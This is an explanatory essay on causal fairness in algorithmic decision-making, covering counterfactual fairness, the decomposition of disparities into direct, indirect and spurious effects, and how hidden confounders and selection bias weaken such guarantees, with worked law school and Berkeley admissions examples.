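# Causal fairness guarantees under selection bias and hidden confounding

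## What does a causal fairness guarantee promise?

Causal fairness is a branch of algorithmic fairness research that evaluates a prediction or decision by how it would change if a person's race, sex or other protected attribute were different. Lenders, courts, employers and universities use predictions about people, and the data behind those predictions often reflect past discrimination.

Many other fairness criteria are statistical, meaning that they compare groups as they appear in the data. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome, so a yes-or-no prediction must have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. Causal definitions came after several results showed that many statistical criteria cannot hold at the same time except in trivial cases,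 as Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic recount in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (2022).

Statistical criteria also leave out how a disparity arises. In admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe two stylised universities that would both produce this gap. At one, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, regardless of gender, but 70% of men apply to science against 50% of women. The other admits 24% of men and 10% of women, whichever department they apply to. A court would treat these universities very differently, but it could not distinguish them from the 14-point gap alone.

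### The law school example

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes its main example from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), admission test score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school. A school might want to predict an applicant's first-year grade without letting race or sex bias the prediction.

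Deleting race and sex from the inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, fails here. They believe that social factors tied to race and sex affect GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, so a predictor that uses only GPA and LSAT is still influenced by race and sex. To remove that influence, an analyst needs some account of how the scores come about.

### Structural causal models

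A structural causal model is that account in the form of equations. It has observed variables, noise variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and its noise. A toy version of the law school model, with made-up numbers, needs only two groups. Let A = 1 for students from a disadvantaged group and A = 0 for everyone else, and let

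GPA = 3.2 − 0.2·A + ε_G

LSAT = 160 − 6·A + ε_L

The noise terms ε_G and ε_L cover whatever else moves the two scores, such as preparation, talent or a bad night's sleep.

A causal graph is the same model without the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, here from A to GPA and from A to LSAT, and a two-headed arrow between any two variables with a hidden common cause. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out, it rules out an effect, while including one only allows for an effect.

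An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting A = 0 for everyone differs from looking only at the people who have A = 0, because those people may also differ from everyone else in other ways. Nobody can literally assign a person's race, but Kusner and colleagues treat such an intervention as shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which can be made individually, such as changing the name on a job application.

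### How to compute a counterfactual

A counterfactual concerns one particular person. Here, it is what a student's scores would have been if A had been different. For a student with A = 1, a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 158, the calculation has three steps.

1. **Infer the noise** (abduction). The equations predict a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT of 154 for a student with A = 1 and no noise. This student did better on both, so ε_G = 0.3 and ε_L = 4.
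2. **Change A** (action). Replace the student's A = 1 with A = 0.
3. **Recompute** (prediction). Keep the same noise and solve the equations again. The GPA becomes 3.2 + 0.3 = 3.5 and the LSAT becomes 160 + 4 = 164.

The noise is what makes this the same student in both worlds.

The data often don't determine the noise exactly, so the first step gives a probability distribution for it. Suppose an unmeasured trait K, which Kusner and colleagues call knowledge, also affects GPA, so that GPA = 3.2 − 0.2·A + 0.3·K + e. Let K be normally distributed across students with mean 0 and variance 1, and let e be normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. Our student's GPA is 0.3 points above the level expected for A = 1. Since the difference could come from K or from e, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for K, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The other two steps use this whole distribution. If the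 calculation draws new values of e, the counterfactual GPA also has a distribution.

### Counterfactual fairness

Write Ŷ for the predictor, X for the person's observed features other than A, and U for the noise. Kusner and colleagues define Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for every x and a, every prediction y, and every other value a′ that A could take,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

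Both sides describe the same person, with observed features x and attribute a. The left side leaves A as it is, while the right side sets it to a′ and lets everything downstream of A change too. The definition requires the two distributions of predictions to match.

Unawareness fails this test for the student above. Suppose a school predicts first-year grades, in standard-deviation units, as 0.5·(GPA − 3.2) + 0.05·(LSAT − 160). The student's actual scores give a prediction of −0.05, while the counterfactual scores, a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT of 164, give 0.35. The prediction would have been 0.40 higher had A been different.

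If the school now predicts with 0.5·ε_G + 0.05·ε_L, the result is 0.35 in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, because changing A does not affect the noise terms. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any function of variables that are not downstream of A is counterfactually fair. Intervening on A changes only what lies downstream of it, so the predictor's inputs, and therefore its output, have the same distribution under a and a′.

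To recover the noise, the school has to know A. In terms of observed variables, the fair predictor is the unaware predictor plus 0.4·A. Our student gets 0.35, while a student with A = 0 and the same record, 3.3 and 158, gets −0.05. Counterfactual fairness allows this difference because it compares a person with their own counterfactual self, not with another person who has the same scores. This use of A puts it in some tension with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which, as Plečko and Bareinboim describe it, prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision process.

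Including A among the inputs does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, as another example from Kusner and colleagues shows. An insurer predicts accidents Y from car colour X. Aggressive driving U causes both accidents and a preference for red cars, while race A affects only the preference for red cars. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. If the insurer uses a regression of Y on X alone, it charges one race more. A regression on both X and A gives (γ/β)·X − (αγ/β)·A, which simplifies to γU and is counterfactually fair. But if A also affects accidents, so that Y = γU + ηA, the same regression includes the ηA term in its predictions, which are then no longer fair. Whether an ordinary regression is counterfactually fair therefore depends on the causal structure, which the regression output does not reveal.

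Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption for building a fair predictor:

- Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not downstream of A. The law school data have none, since race and sex plausibly affect every score.
- Level 2 adds a hidden variable, here knowledge K, which is independent of race and sex and influences GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. The predictor uses the inferred K.
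- Level 3 treats each score as a part due to race and sex plus an error term, as in the toy model. The error terms must be independent of race and sex, though they may be correlated with one another.

On held-out students, the root-mean-square error was 0.873 for the predictor with all the features, 0.894 for the unaware predictor, 0.918 for the Level 3 predictor and 0.929 for the Level 2 predictor. The two counterfactually fair predictors, Levels 2 and 3, therefore had errors about 5 to 6% higher than the predictor with all the features.

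They then checked the two unfair predictors by simulating students from the fitted Level 2 model, first with their actual race and sex and then with counterfactual ones. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, but changing sex had little effect because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to the scores. This check assumes the Level 2 model is true, so it is not evidence that the model is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to see how the method behaves on a finite sample when its assumptions hold.

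Kusner and colleagues define fairness through individual counterfactuals rather than requiring only that the average prediction stay the same when everyone's A is set to one value or the other. They reject the average requirement because a predictor could meet it while treating half the people much worse, and the other half much better, than their counterfactual selves.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

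Counterfactual fairness blocks every causal route from A to the prediction, which is sometimes more than people want. Many would accept the first Berkeley university, where gender affects admission only through the choice of department. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues also give a path-specific version of their definition, in which the analyst marks some routes as acceptable. Applying this version, or auditing a past decision, requires splitting the disparity by route.

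*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses a template called the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A; observed confounders Z, such as age, which A does not affect but may be associated with; mediators W, which A affects and which in turn affect the outcome; and the outcome Y. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, but must assume that no hidden common cause connects the groups, except possibly A and Z.

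The *direct effect* is the part of the disparity that runs straight from A to Y. The *indirect effect* runs through W, and the *spurious effect* comes from Z. In a linear model each is a product of coefficients. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that students with A = 1 start law school two years older on average, and that

W = −0.5·A − 0.1·Z + noise

Y = −0.1·A + 0.4·W − 0.05·Z + noise

where W is the test score and Y the first-year grade, both in standard-deviation units, and Z is age in years above 21. The direct effect is −0.1. The indirect effect is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. For the spurious effect, each extra year costs 0.05 directly and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 through the test score, so two years cost 0.18. The three add up to −0.48, which is exactly the difference in average grades between the groups.

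Outside linear models the simple sum can break down. Imagine a scholarship that goes only to students who belong to group 1 and took a preparatory course, and suppose that everyone in group 1 takes the course and nobody in group 0 does. The disparity is 100 points. Yet changing a group 0 student's membership alone wins them nothing, and neither does giving them the course alone, so both effects are zero when measured from group 0. Zhang and Bareinboim's general formula avoids the problem by measuring some of the effects in the reverse direction. Let Y(1, W(0)) be the outcome a person would have with A = 1 but with the mediators they would have had under A = 0. Then

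- direct = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]
- reverse indirect = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]
- reverse spurious = E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1) | A = 1]

and the observed disparity, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], equals the direct effect minus the other two. In the scholarship case the direct effect is 0 and the reverse indirect effect is −100 points, because taking away the course loses a group 1 member the award. Zero minus −100 gives back the full disparity.

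Nobody ever observes Y(1, W(0)), since it mixes two worlds. Under the standard fairness model, though, Zhang and Bareinboim show that ordinary data are enough. The direct effect becomes

Σ_{z,w} [E(Y | A=1, z, w) − E(Y | A=0, z, w)] · P(w | A=0, z) · P(z | A=0).

The formula compares members of the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, then averages the differences using the mix of people in group 0. At Berkeley this means comparing men and women who applied to the same department. The average difference is zero for the first stylised university and 14 points for the second. If the model holds, the department records therefore let us distinguish the two universities, which we could not do from the overall gap.

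Applied papers still use this decomposition. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) splits the gap between women's and men's probability of low income in the Adult dataset, which comes from US census records. The gap is about 19 percentage points, and the direct effect accounts for about 16 of them under the paper's causal assumptions. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same template and three effects to language models.

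An average effect of zero does not show that decisions are fair to everyone, because opposite effects can cancel out. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than comparable young men, and 20 points more likely to hire older women than comparable older men. The direct effect averaged over all applicants is zero, but among female applicants, who are younger on average, it is 3.6 points.

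### Confounding, selection and identifiability

A *hidden confounder* is an unmeasured common cause of two variables in the model. In Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, knowledge K is a hidden confounder because it affects GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. That model falls outside the standard fairness model, which allows no hidden common cause of the mediators and the outcome. An analyst who used the formula above to compare students with the same GPA and LSAT score would not, in general, get the direct effect of race.

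The *selection variable* S is 1 for people who enter the data and 0 for those who don't. The law school survey contains only people who went to law school, so anyone who never applied or was rejected by every school has S = 0.

A *collider* is a variable with two causes, and conditioning on it makes those causes statistically dependent. Suppose a school enrols anyone with either a high GPA or a high LSAT score. Any student there with a low LSAT score must have a high GPA, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. Selection is often a collider, and a dataset of only people with S = 1 has already conditioned on it.

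*Ignorability* is the assumption that potential outcomes are independent of A. For features X, this means that X(a), the features a person would have under A = a, is independent of the person's actual A. A randomised trial ensures this by design, because the coin toss that assigns treatment doesn't depend on how a patient would respond. Fawkes and colleagues show that the usual counterfactual fairness models also imply ignorability, since they give A no causes within the model and make all the noise terms independent. In the law school data, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have the same features as the women who applied.

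A quantity is *identifiable* if the observed data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The direct effect at Berkeley is not identifiable from the 14-point gap alone, but it is identifiable from the department records under the standard fairness model. Collecting more data of the same kind does not make a quantity identifiable. In the published version of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) prove that the direct, indirect and spurious effects are identifiable under the standard fairness model, both for the whole population and for each group. They also show that most effects for people with a particular value of a mediator, such as a particular test score, are not identifiable even when the full causal graph is known.

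### What the word "guarantee" covers

A causal fairness guarantee is a conditional statement: if the causal model is correct, then this predictor is counterfactually fair, or the protected attribute A has no direct effect on this decision. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. They usually also include the absence of hidden confounders and selection.

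Data can support the "if" only so far. Go back to the toy equation for test scores, LSAT = 160 − 6·A + ε_L, and suppose ε_L is symmetric around zero. Now consider a rival equation in which the noise changes sign between the groups:

LSAT = 160 − 6·A + (1 − 2A)·ε_L

Both equations produce the same distribution of scores in each group. Even an experiment that assigned A at random could not tell them apart, because no one sees the same student under both values of A. But for our student with A = 1 and a score of 158, the original equation gives a counterfactual score of 164 and the rival gives 156. Under the rival, changing A would lower the school's supposedly fair prediction for this student from 0.35 to −0.05, so the predictor is unfair.

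The rival equation is far-fetched because it supposes that whatever helps a student in one group would hurt them in the other. But that judgment requires background knowledge and can't be made from the scores alone. More generally, Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations, so analysts should treat the untestable parts of a model as provisional conjectures.

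The model can be partly tested. If the noise is recoverable from the data and independent of A, as in the toy model, then a predictor that uses only the noise must satisfy demographic parity, so a clear gap between the groups' predictions would show that the model is wrong. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because the school's predictor has identical distributions in both groups even when the sign-flipping equation is true, provided the two noise terms are independent. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which still uses the law school data and the Level 2 method, puts the same condition on its own guarantee and says that bias may persist "despite statistical alignment" if the inferred ability variable remains entangled with race.

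## Why do most methods assume no hidden confounders and no selection?

The main causal fairness methods all restrict hidden confounding, and none of them models selection. Some researchers state the restriction explicitly, as Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) do when they compare causal and statistical measures of discrimination "under the assumption that there is no confounder". More often the restriction is implicit in the causal graph, and readers have to infer it from the missing arrows.

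The table below covers five methods, including two not discussed above. These two remove the effect of A only along routes the analyst has marked as unfair. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) fits the prediction model under a constraint that keeps this effect small. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the variables on the unfair routes and then predicts from the corrected values.

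| Method | Hidden confounders | Causes of A | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | Allowed among the other variables if independent of A | None outside the protected attributes | Not modelled |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Allowed where the effect of interest stays identifiable | Observed causes allowed; race and sex treated as randomised | Not modelled |
| Zhang and Bareinboim | None between groups of variables, except between A and the observed confounders Z | Z, or a hidden cause shared with Z | Not modelled |
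| Chiappa and Gillam | None; noise terms are independent | None in the models they fit | Not modelled |
| *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* | As in Zhang and Bareinboim | A hidden cause shared with Z | Not modelled |

"No hidden confounders" is therefore a loose description. In practice, all five methods rule out a hidden cause shared by A and the outcome, but some allow other hidden confounders. Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model is built around one, knowledge. Nabi and Shpitser's graph for the Adult census data has two: one links marital status to income, and the other links education to occupation and working hours. They can still identify the combined effect that sex has on income directly and through marital status.

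### What independent noise makes possible

Some assumption is unavoidable because observational data alone almost never determine a counterfactual, according to the causal hierarchy theorem cited by Plečko and Bareinboim. Assuming that the noise terms are independent provides much of the missing information.

The assumption first connects the graph to the data. Suppose the graph is A → W → Y, where A is gender, W is the department an applicant chooses and Y is admission. If the three noise terms are independent, then A and Y are independent among people with the same W, because the only path between them runs through W. A general rule called d-separation lets an analyst read such independences off any graph. At Berkeley, this means that men and women who apply to the same department must have equal admission rates unless gender has a direct effect.

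Suppose an applicant's unrecorded schooling affects both the choice of department and admission. Men and women in the same department may then differ in schooling, so their admission rates could differ even if gender has no direct effect on admission. Fawkes and colleagues point out that standard tools of causal inference, including the usual rules for choosing which variables to adjust for, rely on d-separation and so can fail when the noise terms are dependent.

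Independent noise also identifies outcomes that mix two worlds, such as Y(1, W(0)), the outcome with A = 1 but with the mediator as it would have been under A = 0. With no observed confounders, the derivation has three lines:

P(Y(1, W(0)) = y)

= Σ_w P(Y(1, w) = y | W(0) = w) · P(W(0) = w)

= Σ_w P(Y(1, w) = y) · P(W(0) = w)

= Σ_w P(y | A = 1, w) · P(w | A = 0)

The first line splits people by the value of W(0). The second drops the condition W(0) = w, which is valid only if Y(1, w) and W(0) are independent. This holds if the noise terms are independent, because Y(1, w) varies only with the outcome's noise and W(0) only with the mediator's. The third line replaces interventions with ordinary conditional probabilities, which requires that no hidden cause links A, W and Y.

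Suppose 60% of group 0 take a preparatory course, and in group 1 the success rate is 70% with the course and 40% without it. The formula gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. But if motivation affects both taking the course and succeeding, the 70% success rate among group 1 students who chose the course may differ from the rate if group 1 students were given it, so 58% may be wrong.

Even a randomised experiment could not directly check the second line, because Y(1, w) and W(0) belong to different worlds, so nobody can observe both for the same person.

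Chiappa and Gillam note that simple methods such as regression no longer recover the effect when a confounder is hidden. They suggest fitting a model with an explicit hidden variable instead. However, the resulting estimate depends on what the analyst assumes about that variable.

For counterfactual fairness, assuming no hidden confounders and no selection gives ignorability, which lets an analyst use the women's actual scores to learn how the men would have scored as women. Fawkes and colleagues explain that without ignorability, even the group-level distribution of those counterfactual scores is unidentifiable. An analyst could build a model in which the noise depends on A, but the data cannot determine which of the many such models is right, and the choice could change which predictions count as fair.

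### When the graph comes from the data

The methods in the table start from a graph that the analyst supplies. An analyst who doesn't know the graph can try to learn it with a causal discovery algorithm, which infers the arrows from independences in the data. Learning the graph matters for work such as *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), where building a fair predictor depends on knowing which variables are downstream of A.

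Common discovery algorithms assume that every common cause of two variables in the data is itself in the data. They also assume that sample selection does not depend on the variables, and that the data are *faithful* to the graph, meaning that two variables are independent only when the graph separates them. Faithfulness rules out effects that exactly cancel. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) adopts d-separation and faithfulness, following earlier work on causal fairness, even though it needs no graph in advance.

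A made-up example shows how selection can mislead such an algorithm. In the full population, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 pass a test, and A causes the difference. In group 0, 40% of those who passed and 40% of those who failed apply to a school. In group 1, 40% of those who passed apply, but only 10% of those who failed. The pass rate among group 1 applicants is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, the same as among group 0 applicants.

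Given data only on applicants, an algorithm finds no association between A and the test result, so it draws no arrow between them. A predictor based on the test result would then count as counterfactually fair, although A affects who passes. I chose these numbers to balance exactly, but in a small sample an approximate balance would lead to the same result. Some algorithms allow for hidden variables and selection, but their graphs are less definite.

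### Why the same data cannot test the assumption

Zhang and Bareinboim observe that their standard fairness model implies no independence among its four groups of variables, so it can fit any distribution over them. Data on those variables alone therefore cannot refute the model, however strong the hidden confounding is.

Two analyses in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* show how much the results can depend on which variables are treated as confounders and mediators. Both use the standard fairness model to split the income gap in the Adult data. The analysis described earlier treats education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, and finds a direct effect of about 16 points out of 19. The other treats relationship status and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. It finds a gap of about 17 points, with a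 direct effect of −0.5 points and a spurious effect of 16.8 points, nearly all of it from relationship status.

If relationship status is a confounder, the earlier analysis omitted an important variable. The data can't show whether it is one, but background knowledge gives a reason to doubt it. The relationship categories in the Adult data include "husband" and "wife", so they depend on sex by definition. Nabi and Shpitser, as well as Chiappa and Gillam, also treat marital status as something that sex affects. Treating relationship status as a mediator would turn much of the spurious effect into an indirect effect of sex and greatly change the conclusion about fairness.

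Models with stronger assumptions, such as recovered noise that is independent of A, can be partly tested. Chiappa and Gillam show that a model can fail such a test simply because one of its equations has the wrong form. When they generated data with an extra non-linear term in A and the observed confounder, their fitted noise absorbed the term and became dependent on A. They therefore add a hidden variable and penalise any dependence between its inferred values and A during training.

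The penalty makes the fitted model look more like one with independent noise, but that is not evidence that the real noise is independent. Kusner and colleagues object similarly to an earlier method with such a penalty. They argue that forcing inferred variables to be independent of A is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and that the model needs its own causal justification.

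### Does the protected attribute share causes with anything?

Kusner and colleagues want the set of protected attributes to include the causes of those attributes, partly for fairness. If race is protected but a mother's race is not, a predictor could use the mother's race and still satisfy their definition. They also expect a demographic attribute A to have no common cause with the outcome. If there are no common causes, independent noise implies ignorability.

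Assuming no hidden confounders is a reasonable approximation for sex at birth. Nabi and Shpitser describe gender as "randomized at conception" and conclude that confounding is no longer a concern. Fawkes and colleagues accept comparing birth sex in a whole population to a large randomised trial, but only as an approximation. But fairness datasets usually cover applicants, borrowers or defendants, and Fawkes and colleagues prove that this kind of selection generally breaks the independence that randomisation provides.

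Race is a much harder case. Nabi and Shpitser also describe race as randomised when setting up a simulation, but Fawkes and colleagues reject that assumption even in a whole population. In the United States and many other countries, a child's race is associated with parental education, the family's economic position and neighbourhood, all of which affect later outcomes.

Suppose wealthy parents add 10 points to a child's LSAT score and race has no other influence on it. Suppose also that 70% of families in group 0 are wealthy, compared with 30% in group 1. The average scores then differ by 7 − 3 = 4 points. A model that omits family wealth and assumes race and LSAT score share no causes attributes all 4 points to race. Its counterfactuals add 4 points to every group 1 student's score, even if their parents are wealthy, while poor students in group 0 get no adjustment for their poverty.

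Adding the parents' race to the graph, an option Kusner and colleagues raise, does not solve the problem. Fawkes and colleagues reply that the parents' race is associated with the same advantages one generation back. An analyst could keep adding generations without reaching one in which race was unrelated to circumstances.

The right counterfactual also depends on what race is. On an essentialist view, race is separate from wealth, so changing only race in the example should leave every score unchanged. On a constructivist view, racial categories are socially real and inseparable from historical differences in resources and opportunities, so a counterfactual change of race might have to change family wealth too. Even then, adding 4 points for everyone would be wrong. If nobody would lose wealth, students with wealthy parents should gain nothing and the other group 1 students should gain about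 5.7 points on average.

Fawkes and colleagues connect this difficulty with Sen and Wasow's description of race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning a collection of elements such as skin colour, name and neighbourhood, rather than one thing that an experimenter could change. They also cite critics, including Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who question whether causal models of race make sense. If differences in resources are part of what race is, then an arrow from race to resources misdescribes the relationship, and it is unclear what a counterfactual should hold fixed.

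In reply, Kusner and colleagues call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They read a change of race as shorthand for more specific changes. This reading fits experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which make one such change, to the race that an employer perceives. Nabi and Shpitser cite similar experiments. They also quote a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted differently had the employee's race been different and everything else the same.

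I think these replies succeed for direct effects on a particular decision. An experimenter who randomises the name on an application ensures that the name shares no causes with the applicant's qualifications. The replies give much less support to a counterfactual that changes a student's race from birth and recalculates every later score. They may show that this counterfactual is meaningful, but not that race shares no causes with the scores.

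### What the exceptions cover

The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim allows only one kind of hidden confounder, a common cause of A and the observed confounders Z. In their graph for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, two-headed arrows between race and age and between race and gender represent such causes. The analyst doesn't need to know why defendants of different races differ in age, as long as the data include age.

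In the LSAT example, this exception would help only a school that recorded family wealth and included it in Z. For a school without that information, wealth would be a hidden common cause of race and the score.

The exception also requires that Z and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Suppose A is race, Z is zip code, and Y is loan repayment. Family history affects both race and zip code, while unrecorded savings affect both zip code and repayment. Zip code is then a collider. Among people with the same zip code, race is correlated with savings, so adjusting for zip code creates a spurious gap in repayment. If zip code instead affected race directly and nothing else linked them, the adjustment would still work. Zhang and Bareinboim treat an arrow from Z to A and a hidden common cause of the two as interchangeable, which is safe only if the model's other restrictions hold.

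Plečko and Bareinboim discuss in an appendix how to relax the assumption of no hidden confounding. Zhang and Bareinboim give an extended model with hidden confounders, but identifying its effects generally requires more than ordinary data. They propose a form of randomisation that yields outcomes for people who would naturally have had one value of A but received another. An experimenter can randomise the name on an application in this way, but not a person's race from birth.

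Nabi and Shpitser list three options for cases where hidden confounding makes an unfair effect unidentifiable: measure the confounder or a good proxy for it, target a broader effect that is identifiable, or calculate bounds. Targeting the broader effect limits discrimination only if that effect is at least as large as the unfair one, as it is, for example, when all the routes it includes push the outcome in the same direction. They reject another proposed repair, deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable. They argue that if the original graph represents what the analyst believes, fairness in the altered graph is no reason to expect fairness in the real world.

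## What goes wrong when a confounder is hidden?

A hidden confounder distorts effect estimates differently depending on which two variables it links. A small linear model illustrates this. Let A be 0 or 1 for group membership, M a mediator such as a test score, and Y an outcome such as a first-year grade. Moving from group 0 to group 1 raises M by 1, and each unit of M raises Y by 1, so the true indirect effect of A on Y is 1. The true direct effect is 0.

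An analyst who sees only A, M and Y regresses Y on A and M, and takes the coefficient on A as the direct effect. For the indirect effect, the analyst multiplies the coefficient on M by the difference in M between the groups.

We now add an unmeasured variable U with variance 1. U affects M, Y or both, and each unit of U adds 1 to each variable it affects. If U is linked to A, its mean is 0.5 higher in group 1 than in group 0.

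| Hidden confounder links | Estimated direct effect (true value 0) | Estimated indirect effect (true value 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A and M | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| M and Y | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

**A and Y.** Group 1 has more U, which raises Y. If the regression omits U, the coefficient on A includes the difference due to U. The groups do differ by 1.5, but 0.5 of that disparity is spurious, and the analyst reports that 0.5 as direct discrimination. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives the example of predicting prison sentences from data that omit defendants' housing, family background and birthplace. If these factors differ by race and affect sentences, their effect can appear in a model as an effect of race.

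When U confounds A and M, the extra U in group 1 raises its test scores, and the analyst attributes all of that increase to A. The estimated indirect effect is therefore too large. The estimated direct effect is still correct, because U affects Y only through M and the regression compares people with the same M.

**M and Y.** Here U has nothing to do with A, yet the estimated direct effect is wrong and nonzero. This is the least intuitive case, and the next part works through it. Schröder and colleagues do not include it among their three types of confounding, which all involve A. Their third type, in addition to the two above, is a hidden common cause of A and the observed confounders Z, which the standard fairness model already allows.

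A predictor may use several features, such as GPA and LSAT score, that share a hidden cause. That cause can distort the noise terms an analyst uses to build a counterfactually fair predictor.

### A direct effect that does not exist

The last row of the table comes from these equations, where U, e₁ and e₂ are independent of each other and of A, and each has variance 1:

M = A + U + e₁

Y = M + U + e₂

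Suppose two students, one from each group, have the same test score, M = 2. For the student in group 0, U + e₁ must equal 2. For the student in group 1, it must equal 1, because A adds the other 1. U and e₁ have the same variance, so the best linear estimate of U is half of each sum, which is 1 for the first student and 0.5 for the second. The group 1 student therefore probably has less U, which makes the expected Y 0.5 lower.

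In general, the best linear guess of U from A and M is (M − A)/2. Substituting it into the equation for Y gives

M + (M − A)/2 = 1.5·M − 0.5·A.

M is a collider, so comparing people with the same M makes A and U dependent. The regression therefore shows a penalty of 0.5 against group 1, although A does not appear in the equation for Y.

If U instead lowers Y, so that Y = M − U + e₂, the same substitution gives 0.5·M + 0.5·A, and the regression shows a false bonus for group 1. If A has a real direct effect of 0.5, so that Y = 0.5·A + M + U + e₂, the result is 1.5·M + 0·A, and an audit based on this regression would miss the direct effect entirely.

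The size of the error follows a simple formula. Suppose A changes M by α, each unit of U changes M by δ and Y by γ, and e₁ has variance σ². The coefficient on A is then off by

−αγδ / (δ² + σ²).

The error is zero if A has no effect on M, or if U affects only one of M and Y. Its direction depends on the signs of α, γ and δ, which an analyst may know even without measuring U. Suppose group 1 is disadvantaged, so that A lowers test scores, while unrecorded motivation raises both scores and grades. Then α is negative and γ and δ are positive, so the error favours group 1, and real discrimination against the group would look smaller than it is or disappear.

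A regression of Y on A alone still gives the correct total effect of 1, because U is independent of A. Only the split into direct and indirect effects is wrong, but an analyst would use that split to repair the decision. If a school believed the −0.5 estimate and added 0.5 to every group 1 student's result, it would be compensating for discrimination that never happened, and would widen the gap between the groups from 1 to 1.5.

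### When the noise terms are wrong

A counterfactually fair predictor has to use an analyst's estimates of the noise terms, and changing A can change those estimates even though it does not change the true noise terms.

In the earlier case where U links A and M, the groups differ in M by 1.5, so an analyst who assumes no confounding estimates each student's noise as M − 1.5·A. If one student's A changed from 1 to 0 while U and e₁ stayed the same, M would fall by 1 and −1.5·A would rise by 1.5, so the estimated noise would rise by 0.5. Any predictor that adds in this estimate therefore gives the student 0.5 less than it would have given the same student in group 0.

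This is not visible in the predictions. The estimated noise has the same average in both groups, so the predictions pass a comparison of group averages even though every group 1 student is worse off than their counterfactual self.

Confounding between covariates is more complicated. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) return to the law school data with a model in which race affects GPA and LSAT score, and GPA also affects LSAT score. They let the noise terms of the two scores be correlated, as they would be if the scores shared a hidden cause. They warn that if an analyst ignores this correlation, the computed noise terms may depend on race, and a predictor built on them may be unfair.

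Whether it actually is unfair depends on how the analyst fits the equations. The worked example has the right shape, with M as GPA and Y as LSAT score. If the analyst regresses Y on both A and M, the estimated noise in Y is

Y − 1.5·M + 0.5·A = 0.5·U − 0.5·e₁ + e₂.

A has dropped out. Both coefficients are wrong, but the errors cancel, and a predictor that uses this noise term is still counterfactually fair.

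Suppose the analyst knows, correctly, that A has no direct effect on Y and leaves it out of the regression. With groups of equal size, the coefficient on M is then about 1.44, and the estimated noise is

Y − 1.44·M = −0.44·A + 0.56·U − 0.44·e₁ + e₂.

Changing A from 1 to 0 now raises the estimated noise by 0.44, and the predictor is unfair. The only mistake in this analyst's graph is the missing two-headed arrow between the scores. In this case the estimated noise differs between the groups on average, so checking the residuals would reveal a problem.

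The lucky cancellation requires an equation flexible enough to absorb the confounding. Kilbertus and colleagues use a fixed set of functions of each variable and penalize large coefficients, so their fitted models may not be flexible enough. They also calculate how unfair a predictor can become at a given level of correlation, a form of sensitivity analysis.

### Berkeley, 1973

The Berkeley admissions data are the standard example of why an analyst should compare applicants within departments. They also show how a confounder of the mediator (department) and the outcome (admission) can bias that comparison.

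For the fall of 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 3,738 of 8,442 male applicants (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 female applicants (34.6%), a gap of just under 10 percentage points. The 14-point gap that fairness papers often quote comes from the six largest departments alone. If Berkeley had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more women.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could examine, only four had a statistically significant shortage of admitted women, totaling 26 women. Six had a significant shortage of admitted men, totaling 64 men.

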